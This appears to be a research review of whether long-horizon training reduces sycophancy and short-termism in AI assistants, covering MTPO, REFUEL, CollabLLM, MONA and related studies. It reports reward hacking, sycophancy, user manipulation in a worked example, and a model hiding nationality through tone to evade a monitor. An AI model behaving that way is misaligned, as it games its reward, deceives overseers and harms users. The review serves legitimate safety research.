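If the model has changed since it wrote a reply, developers can adjust by giving that reply a weight equal to its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. These weights become unstable for long replies. If the new model gives each of 300 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the reply's weight is 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. A few old replies can then dominate the update.

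A reward model or value function can make better use of old results because it learns which conversations tend to end well and can then score new ones. ArCHer trains its value function on stored conversations for this reason. But those conversations came from earlier in the same training run, so much less had changed since then than would change in eight months. Repeated training would also be slow, since five rounds that each waited eight months for new outcomes would take more than three years.

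Many users will never report back. Suppose 1,000 people quit their jobs on the assistant's advice, and 600 of them are glad they did. If half of the satisfied users answer a follow-up question but only a fifth of the others do, the developer hears from 300 satisfied users and 80 unhappy ones. The advice appears to have worked for 79% of people instead of 60%. Surveying more people wouldn't correct this, because satisfied users would still answer more often. Nearly everyone in the British advice trial answered the follow-up questions, but they had signed up for a study.

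Other events, such as illness, family news and changes in the job market, also affect the November score. Suppose they add a variance of 30 to the 10 from the conversation. Measuring the effect of one flattering reply would then take 320 conversations of each kind instead of 80. A recession could also bias the comparison if the assistant had flattered users more often in the months before it began.

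Records of real conversations may not even show whether a reply helped or harmed. Suppose the assistant encouraged confident users to quit and advised anxious users to stay, and everyone was happy in November. Encouragement might have worked for everyone while caution would have failed the confident users, or caution might have worked for everyone while encouragement would have failed the anxious ones. Zhang proves that if the records don't show who was confident, both explanations fit them equally well. Yet encouragement is better on average in the first case and worse in the second.

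A developer can avoid this problem by having the assistant choose at random between reasonable replies to similar users in the same month. Language models already choose their words partly at random, which helps if the records include the model's full input. But deliberately giving some people advice that may be worse is harder to justify when the advice is about resigning from a job than when it is about a podcast.

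Collecting outcomes also raises privacy problems. To score advice about quitting a job, a developer would have to learn about the user's work, income and perhaps health, and keep that information linked to the original conversation for months. Scoring advice about a quarrel with a brother would involve details about the brother, who may never have used the assistant. Asking for permission gives users some control, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which adds another source of bias.

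## Does rewarding the whole conversation reduce short-sighted behaviour?

Developers can reward an assistant for more than a single reply without waiting for long-term outcomes. They can have a language model play the user, so that a whole conversation takes minutes at most, and reward the assistant for how the conversation went. This multi-turn training has taught assistants to ask useful questions and do better in later turns. But it doesn't stop reward hacking when the judge still scores each reply as it is written. No published study appears to have tested whether multi-turn training helps an assistant hold a correct position under repeated pressure.

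### Comparing finished conversations

Two early methods appeared in 2024. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* introduced MTPO, which learns from comparisons between complete conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* introduced REFUEL, which uses a reward model's score for a complete conversation. Both change the assistant in roughly this way:

π_new(reply) ∝ π_old(reply) × e^(ηQ),

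where Q is the expected quality of the finished conversation if the assistant gives this reply and then behaves as usual, and η sets the size of the step. The formula for ordinary RLHF has the same shape, but with the score of the reply itself in place of Q.

Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job. Conversations average a final score of 7 when the assistant first asks about savings and 6 when it answers at once. With η = 0.5, one round of training multiplies the odds of asking first, relative to answering at once, by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

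The main MTPO experiment trained a teacher to explain a topic to a simulated student over about ten turns. Some students liked discussion and others liked lectures, and the teacher didn't know which in advance. The cleanest comparison used ordinary RLHF for both teachers and varied only whether they were trained on judgements of single replies or of whole conversations. Google's Gemini Ultra, which judged the results, chose the teacher trained on whole conversations in 55% of comparisons when the teachers had 770 million parameters and 82% when they had 3 billion. The best version of MTPO won 72% of comparisons against single-reply training with the smaller model and about 94% with the larger one.

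The researchers told the single-reply judge to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation, so asking for a forecast didn't close the gap. They also trained a teacher by continuing the conversation to its end from each of the two replies before comparing them. A smaller judge rated this teacher about equal to the one trained on forecasts, and preferred the teacher trained with whole-conversation RLHF to either about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that such comparisons go out of date as training changes what the teacher does next.

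The judge was told to consider qualities such as clarity, enthusiasm and encouragement, as well as whether the student understood the topic. A lively lesson could therefore score well even if the student learned little. In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer was trained to get the highest possible price. Looking further ahead also helps the dealer do this, but the customer doesn't benefit.

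### How much of the gain comes from the horizon?

REFUEL makes two changes at once by rewarding the whole conversation and training the assistant on conversations it has held itself. The usual approach takes the earlier turns from a dataset, so the assistant never learns to cope with its own previous replies.

*Regressing the Relative Future* tested the two changes separately. An 8-billion-parameter assistant talked for up to five turns with a larger model playing the user. GPT-4 then compared these conversations with those of the starting model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant, averaged over the five turns, for REFUEL and three versions of a closely related method.

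| What training rewarded | Earlier turns from a dataset | Earlier turns from the assistant itself |
|---|---|---|
| The final reply | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The whole conversation | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

The longer horizon and practice on the assistant's own conversations each added only between two and three points. Each test used 500 conversations, so the margin of error for a single turn is about four points, and chance could explain part of either gain.

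REFUEL's advantage appeared late in the conversation. At the first turn, it won 55% of comparisons, while the version trained on final replies in recorded conversations won 60%. By the fifth turn, REFUEL won 59% and the other version won 48%.

Another experiment used questions that real people had asked in recorded conversations, so the user's messages didn't depend on what the assistant said. On one dataset, an assistant rewarded for the whole conversation, starting from recorded turns, won 34% of comparisons, while one rewarded for the final reply won 70% and one trained with REFUEL won 80%. Rewarding the whole conversation can therefore make an assistant worse if it is trained on conversations unlike its own.

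### Learning to ask before answering

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tackled a common short-sighted habit, which is to answer a vague request immediately instead of finding out what the user wants. Their method generates a reply, simulates a few more turns, and scores the extended conversation. The score is

R = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity,

where the middle term is a penalty for length and a language model judges interactivity from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average of R over the simulated continuations. The length penalty discourages the assistant from dragging out the conversation, because a question costs something unless it leads to a better result.

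The simulated user had a hidden goal, such as an article to write or a program that had to pass certain tests. In one example, the user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The starting model assumed that the user also wanted to delete common words and change capitals to lower case, and it never fully recovered. The trained model first asked what the user needed, and its program passed every test. A judge that rated immediate helpfulness preferred the starting model's opening reply because it looked more complete. Once Wu and colleagues simulated two or three more turns, the trained model's question scored much higher.

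They compared the trained model with the model it started from, Llama-3.1-8B, and with the same model given an instruction to ask questions.

| Measure | Starting model | Told to ask questions | Trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the user's goal | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct answers to hard maths problems | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

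The maths conversations also became about 30% shorter. To isolate the effect of looking further ahead, Wu and colleagues applied the same reward to the immediate reply alone, then to conversations extended by one, two or three turns. Longer extensions generally worked better on the document task, and two extra turns gave most of the benefit for a reasonable amount of computation. This is good evidence that looking ahead can reduce short-termism within a conversation, at least when the developer knows the user's goal and can check whether the assistant achieved it.

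The researchers then asked 201 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the starting model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People also rated the conversation every three turns, and between turns six and nine their ratings fell for the starting model and rose for the trained one. A company that collected ratings only at the beginning would have missed part of the difference.

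Wu and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy. One participant complained that the starting model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", which sounds like sycophancy, but agreeing with someone's ideas for a story is different from endorsing a false belief. The human study also didn't include an assistant trained the same way with a one-turn horizon, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. Participants gave their final ratings as soon as they finished writing, and nobody checked whether a personal statement later got its author into university.

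### Does the first reply get worse?

An assistant that expects a long conversation may put less into its opening reply. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that write programs and play a simple grid game. The researchers trained a model to complete whole tasks, then compared its next steps with those of the original model in identical situations. The trained model chose better than the original in only 47% of the programming situations and 43% of the game situations.

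The trained model's strength was recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error just before the comparison, it chose better in 67% of the programming situations and 66% of the game situations. It went on to complete 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model. During training on these tasks, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10.

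When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained agents' advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. The tasks involved no users, so applying this result to advice is an inference, but a similar problem could arise there. Someone who asks whether to quit their job might resign after one encouraging reply, before the assistant raises the subject of savings at turn three.

The conversation studies contain hints of the same trade-off. REFUEL did worse than the best single-reply method at the first turn, though the difference was close to the margin of error. Wu and colleagues tested their model on a separate set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the starting model, but it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

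Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the number of turns allowed during training, so that the agent couldn't count on having time to correct itself. Developers could do the same by having some simulated users leave after one reply.

### Four replies, each scored as it came

In the conversation studies above, the judge saw how things turned out, at least within the conversation. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, lengthened the horizon without letting the judge see the outcome. Their experiment is the most direct test of whether a longer horizon alone prevents reward hacking.

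The researchers, most of them at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a counsellor. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored its replies. The researchers checked quality separately with MindEval, a test in which the counsellor talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each. A language model then rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical accuracy, ethical conduct and the relationship with the patient.

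They began with ordinary single-turn training. The reward rose throughout, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The counsellor had learned habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of its replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. It also asked several questions at once and explained techniques at unnecessary length. In one conversation, a patient said he had smiled that day because he met his wife after her dental appointment and they had ice cream. The counsellor replied, "I love how you framed it", then asked what she had been like on that first date.

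There were two reasons to hope that multi-turn training would help. The reward model would now see the counsellor's earlier replies, so it might mark down the fourth "Okay" in a row. And the reward would depend on several replies, which makes the effect of any one trick harder for training to pick out. In the new set-up, the counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward for the conversation was the average,

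R = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4.

Training then gave all four replies the same credit.

Much as before, MindEval scores improved and then declined while the reward kept rising. The simplest explanation is that averaging scores doesn't remove a bias they all share. If the reward model scores each reply containing praise 0.4 points too high, the average over four such replies is also 0.4 points too high. The longer horizon would help only if praise at turn one lowered the scores at turns two to four. A patient who felt patronised might react badly enough to lower them, but a polite simulated patient might not.

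This is strong evidence that adding up rewards over more turns is not enough to stop reward hacking, but it is much weaker evidence about rewarding the outcome of a conversation. The horizon grew from one turn to four, but the judge never assessed at turn four whether the reply at turn one had helped. It also had no information about what happened to the patient afterwards, which a hindsight rating would require. MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all scored the conversation as a whole, so this failure doesn't contradict their results.

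The decline in quality is also not the same as short-termism. In the single-turn run, the score for how natural the replies sounded fell most, from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54, so the counsellor mostly became formulaic. Baldo and colleagues don't report a similar breakdown for multi-turn training. Because MindEval's patients and judge are language models, the experiment also can't show whether a real patient would have been worse off.

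### Changing what the judge rewards

Baldo and colleagues had more success with a system they call Dynalize. Every five training steps, a second language model reads a sample of replies and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to like. It writes a description of any new habit, and a judge then checks every reply against the list. The new reward is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of bad habits.

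A reply that scores 1.2 but shows three of the habits therefore drops to −0.3. With these penalties, single-turn training ended with a MindEval score of 3.80 instead of 3.37, and in multi-turn training the score stayed high. Retraining the reward model to give the known habits lower scores didn't work nearly as well. The researchers added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000, but the counsellor learned new ways to exploit the retrained model.

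Two of the penalties from the multi-turn run are for behaviour close to sycophancy. One is for telling patients that an idea is "clever" or "perfect" when they have only agreed to something minor. The other is for calling ordinary remarks "powerful" or "exactly the right instinct". These descriptions were written by a language model that was told to look for flaws, and Baldo and colleagues don't say how often the multi-turn counsellor showed each flaw. The descriptions suggest that the reward model encouraged flattery over four turns, but they don't show whether it did so more or less than over one.

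As with the sycophancy penalty for GPT-5, the improvement came from changing what was scored, not from a longer horizon.

### Teaching a reward model to read the whole conversation

If the judge is the weak point, one remedy is to train it on complete conversations. Most preference data compares only final replies, so a reward model learns little about what makes the earlier turns good or bad. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of conversations that differ over several turns, using one language model to play both the user and the assistant. In the worse conversation of each pair, they altered the user's request before the assistant saw it, so the assistant kept giving answers that didn't quite fit. They then removed the altered request from the record.

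They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the combined set. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to pick one each time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the gap generally widened with more candidates.

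However, Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the new training conversations, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The worse conversations were also worse from the start. Sycophancy is harder to detect, because the early replies seem pleasant and the harm appears later, if at all. The same technique could produce pairs in which one assistant gives in to the user and the other politely maintains its position, but Li and colleagues didn't try this. They also used the reward model only to choose replies, not to train an assistant.

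### Simulated users are too easy to please

Multi-turn training also depends on the model that plays the user. Developers usually give this role to an ordinary assistant, which has learned to be helpful and clear. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 64% of a set of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82% and 84% when leading AI models played the users.

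Phan and colleagues built a more realistic simulator by training it on human conversations, some of which included people's notes on why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The researchers also identified 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as withholding a requirement, changing the goal partway through, or refusing to answer a clarifying question. They rewarded the simulator for behaving in these ways at plausible moments.

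They then trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both with nine other simulated users. The first agent scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Adding written feedback based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. These scores measure task success, and no real people took part in the test. In work that Phan and colleagues cite, Suh and others had 283 people use assistants trained with different simulators.

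Easy-going simulated users could hide sycophancy as well as difficulty. If they accept every correction gracefully, the assistant is never penalised for candour in training. It also gets no practice with users who argue back, such as one who has already decided to resign and repeats the decision more angrily each time the assistant mentions money.

### Holding a correct position under pressure

Early tests of this situation challenged a model's answer once or followed a fixed script. *SPINE* (2026) lets the argument run for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's last reply. The length matters because even a small chance of giving in at each challenge adds up. A model with a 95% chance of withstanding each challenge would have a 77% chance of holding its position through five challenges, but only a 28% chance through 25.

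*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic. Of the failures it identified, 94% came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe. The 94% is partly to be expected, since 90% of the replies in a ten-turn conversation come after the first, but a test that stopped at one reply would still have missed nearly all of these failures. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the pressure to agree builds up when a model has more turns and more chances to reconsider, and that this makes its answers less accurate. More capable models were sometimes more sycophantic, perhaps because they keep better track of what the user wants.

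Other researchers have trained models to resist pressure, but only one reply at a time. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) starts from a correct answer that the user has challenged. It rewards the model if its next answer is correct, with smaller rewards for reasoning steps that bring it closer to one. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) pairs neutral prompts with versions in which the user claims some authority. Its reward has five parts: resistance to pressure, use of the evidence provided, consistency, avoiding agreement for its own sake, and factual accuracy. This reduced sycophancy in all five models trained.

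The table compares these studies with the multi-turn ones, along with the experiments on simulated thumbs-up ratings by Williams and colleagues.

| Study | Turns rewarded together | What earned the reward | Did it test for sycophancy? | Did people test the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* | About 10 | Quality of the whole lesson | No | No |
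| *Regressing the Relative Future* | Up to 5 | Quality of the whole conversation | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | A reply and up to 3 more turns | Task result, brevity and interactivity | No | Yes, 201 |
| Baldo and colleagues | Up to 4 | Average score of the replies | Only indirectly, through penalties for praise | No |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole conversation | Task success | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole task | Task success | No | No |
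| Williams and colleagues | 1 or 2, with some trials of up to 10 | Average of the simulated user's ratings | Yes | No |
| *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* | 1 | Correct answer and useful reasoning | Yes | No |
| *Pressure, What Pressure?* | 1 | Five separate qualities | Yes | No |

Most of the studies that tested for sycophancy rewarded one or two turns, while those with longer horizons measured task success or general quality. Williams and colleagues come closest to studying sycophancy over a longer horizon, but they rewarded the approval of simulated users, which gave their assistant no incentive to maintain a position those users disliked.

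Holding a position may not need a long horizon. If a judge knows the right answer and marks every reply for accuracy, even myopic training will teach the assistant to repeat that answer at turn 25. A long horizon should matter more for preventing the first small concession. Suppose the assistant, to be kind, tells the user at turn one that resigning without savings "could work". Judged alone, that reply might score well. But the user can quote it back in later turns, and the assistant then has to contradict itself or agree. Only training that counts later scores towards the reward for turn one would discourage the concession.

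The judge would also have to notice when an assistant is merely being stubborn or cold. In *FIGS*, an instruction to put accuracy first made the models less sycophantic but also colder towards the user. Without that instruction, Grok 4.6 was both the least sycophantic model and the coldest, failing 26% of the tests of warmth, while no other model failed more than 5.5%. When a stronger model played the user, the measured rate of coldness rose but the rate of sycophancy barely changed. A developer who trained with a weak user simulator could therefore make an assistant less sycophantic without noticing how cold it had become.

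## Can a longer horizon make an assistant manipulate people?

When training gives an early reply credit for later ratings, an assistant can raise its reward by giving better replies later on or by changing the person who rates them. A user who has become more trusting, more dependent or less critical will give the same advice higher ratings. Myopic training gives no credit for such changes, which is the main argument for keeping it.

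### A two-turn example

Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job and rates each of the assistant's two replies from 0 to 10. In the first, the assistant can explain the risks candidly, promise an easy job search, or suggest that the friends who advise caution are jealous. The promise pleases the user, who then looks at job adverts and comes back disappointed. The remark about friends makes the user uncomfortable but leaves them relying on the assistant, and they rate its second reply highly whatever it contains.

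| First reply | Rating at turn one | Rating at turn two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risks | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Promises an easy job search | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Says the friends are jealous | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Myopic training favours the promise, because it has the highest rating at turn one. Training on the total favours the remark about friends, so the longer horizon replaces the short-termist reply with a manipulative one.

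The candid reply has the highest discounted return only if the discount factor γ lies between one third and two thirds. A developer would have to know how users react to all three replies to find that range, and the range would differ for another question or user.

Unlike the positive circuits in Knox and Stone's experiments, this problem doesn't depend on generous ratings. It can arise even when the user reports their feelings accurately at both turns. Williams and colleagues built two-turn settings that gave their assistant the same opportunity.

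### Making users easier to predict

Recommendation systems have a version of this problem. A news app that is rewarded for predicting clicks can learn what its readers like, or it can make their tastes more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied the second possibility, in which an algorithm changes the mix of people or data it later encounters. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and it tested whether a discount factor of 0 reliably hides this one.

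The test is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 points and raises the next one by 1 point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round and one that always defects averages −0.5, but in any single round defecting earns 0.5 more. With γ = 0, the agent should always defect. That is the desired result here, because an agent that gives up reward now to get more later might also change its users to increase its later reward.

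Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, from the same family as the RLHF update, almost always passed. They often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

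Another standard method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It couldn't see its previous move and usually repeated it. It therefore mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. This can make defecting look no better than cooperating, even though defecting gives a higher reward whatever the previous move was.

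Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Adding population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left. The extra shift appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that less accurate systems couldn't exploit the opportunity to change their audience.

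A developer could accidentally give an assistant a long horizon in a similar way. Suppose a company trains ten versions on ratings of single replies, keeps the one that brings back the most users after a month, and starts the next round of training from it. The training in each round is myopic, but the selection between rounds favours any version that happens to make users more dependent.

These experiments involved no language models or real people, and the researchers programmed the simulated readers to change. They show that setting γ = 0 doesn't guarantee that a system won't manipulate people. But they give little reason to think ordinary RLHF fails this way by itself, since the method most like it passed the test.

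### Which version of the person should decide?

Changing someone isn't always wrong, and it is much of what teachers and therapists do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically by letting a person's judgements depend on their state of mind θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. If people rate each step as they feel at the time, training maximises

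R(step 1; θ₁) + R(step 2; θ₂) + R(step 3; θ₃) + …,

and it can raise the total by changing the later values of θ.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If showing him nothing scores 0, training with a horizon of three or more steps favours converting him.

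Bob's original self would want the system never to show him such things, even if he came to like them, while the converted Bob would always want to see them. The horizon determines how many ratings from each version of Bob go into the total, but we can't use it to decide which version to listen to. We can't use the numbers either, because they would fit equally well if Bob hated exercise until a coach persuaded him to take it up, and most people would welcome that change.

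Carroll and colleagues prove that a sufficiently long horizon always makes influence worthwhile if a person can change only once, can't change back, and would then allow the system to earn a higher average reward than it ever could before. Over enough turns, the extra reward exceeds any one-time loss from causing the change. Suppose an assistant averages 7 points a turn with a critical user and 7.5 with an uncritical one, and loses 10 points in poor ratings while making the user less critical. The higher ratings make up for that loss after 20 turns. Discounting can prevent this, since at γ = 0.9 all the later gains together are worth at most 5 points, but at γ = 0.99 they can be worth nearly 50.

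Shortening the horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces people's trust in the site later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A hindsight rating doesn't settle whether a user's earlier or later preferences should count. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, so she would give a high rating at the end, even though her earlier self would have been horrified. Hindsight helps when a user learns a new fact, but it can mislead when the advice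 has changed what the user cares about.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which judgements should count, and find a case where each goes wrong.

| What the system maximises or respects | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment, added up | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| The person's judgement at the end | Ignores everything they objected to earlier |
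| The person's judgement at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| The judgements they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those judgements |
| Their judgement at each moment, but without changing how they would have developed | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Their judgement of the present step only | Allows clickbait |
| One set of judgements chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
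| Only actions that leave every possible version of the person at least as well off as no system would | Often leaves only doing nothing |

The third rule can harm people, even though a system that ignores later opinions has no direct reason to change them. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

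The examples are deliberately simple. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that the developer knows exactly how a person's preferences change. Real developers know much less, so their choice would be harder. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose wishes count, and they hope AI systems can do the same.

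### When the reward is that people come back

Return visits are an attractive long-term measure because a company can record them automatically. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, defines its ideal reward as 1 if a user comes back or stays active within a set period and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same whether the user returned because the service helped or because they felt unable to stop.

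The largest published experiments on chatbots and return visits come from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained small reward models on how users had responded to past messages. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

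A 30-day test used three reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third predicted both together. Each was tested on its own group of at least 10,000 new users. The table compares these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
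|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13%. The margin of error for the day-30 results is about 4.5 percentage points.

The model that barely lengthened conversations had about twice as much effect on return visits as the model that lengthened them most, so conversation length and return visits evidently measure different things. People's explicit ratings measured something else again. In a separate test, choosing replies likely to get the maximum four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

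In the Chai experiment, Irvine and colleagues chose replies using predictions of the user's next few actions, and they didn't update the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer used return visits as the reward. That makes it more striking that signals from the next few messages were enough to change whether people were still using the app a month later. Irvine and colleagues didn't examine whether those people were better off.

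Later studies give some reason for concern. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people keener to come back and less willing to repair their relationships. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found no clear long-term benefit. These studies show that people can want to return to a chatbot even when its advice has worse effects, but neither study trained a chatbot to bring people back, so they don't show that such training causes dependence.

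Good advice can also reduce return visits. Suppose a candid answer settles the question about quitting for 60% of users, and the other 40% come back to discuss it again. A vague, comforting answer settles it for only 30%, so 70% come back. A reward for returning would favour the comforting answer even if nobody had become dependent on the assistant.

Developers are aware of the risk. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains with rewards based on simulated user engagement. It acknowledges in its ethics statement that others could use such rewards to encourage addictive behaviour, but says it aims for long-term satisfaction and constructive engagement. OpenAI counts how often people return to ChatGPT but tests separately for emotional reliance, which makes sense only if frequent use is sometimes a bad sign.

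### Leaving the future to an overseer

A developer can take the future into account without rewarding an assistant for later ratings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose combining short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For each action, the agent receives

score = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what actually follows. Training then sets γ = 0.

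In the job example, suppose the overseer gives the candid reply 2 points for helping the user plan, and sees no future benefit in the other two replies. The candid reply now scores 7 + 2 = 9, the promise 8, and the remark about friends 5. The remark loses because its advantage came from the rating at turn two, which no longer counts towards its score. The overseer doesn't have to recognise it as manipulation for this to work.

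The researchers want to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through two or more steps, all of them necessary. They tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards the first step.

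In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which almost any program could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

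In the second setting, the model rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant, where the right answer was to accept, than for an English one, where it was to reject. The monitor almost never detected this. The MONA version did about as well as it could without using nationality.

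The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and score twice. A fully myopic agent with good approval did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

This is good evidence that cutting off credit from later steps can stop an agent from learning to prepare a trick in advance. However, none of the experiments involved an agent influencing a person over a conversation, and the language-model settings had only two steps. The researchers also designed all three experiments so that ordinary training would go wrong. For the programming task, they told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve much.

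### What short-sighted training gives up

With MONA, an agent learns a long-term strategy only if the overseer can see the point of each step. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have difficulty producing such a move, because an overseer would probably have given it a low rating. An assistant could similarly be rated poorly for asking an odd question that helps uncover, three turns later, the real reason the user hates their job.

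For this reason they don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes developers can usually notice and correct. They intend it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. Even without a reward for long-term tricks, a model might still attempt one, because it could have learned to plan from other parts of its training. They credit this objection to the researcher Richard Ngo.

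The quality of the overseer's forecasts matters too. In the grid, the researchers added random errors to the approval scores. As the errors grew, the myopic agent failed more often, and an agent needed a longer horizon to succeed.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, followed this up on the same grid. In the original researchers' released data for a neural-network agent, the agent used the camera trick in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples which actions lead to good or bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

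That run is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. It's also weak evidence that learned overseers make agents useless, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to insufficient training. The 91.5% and 0% figures come from the original data, so they confirm what that data contained but aren't a new replication.

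### Approval that depends on results

An overseer could make better forecasts by simulating what happens next, as Liang and colleagues did for shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. They had a fixed copy of the model decide on each rewritten application and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Training was still myopic, but the simulation had brought the reward for the trick back into the approval score.

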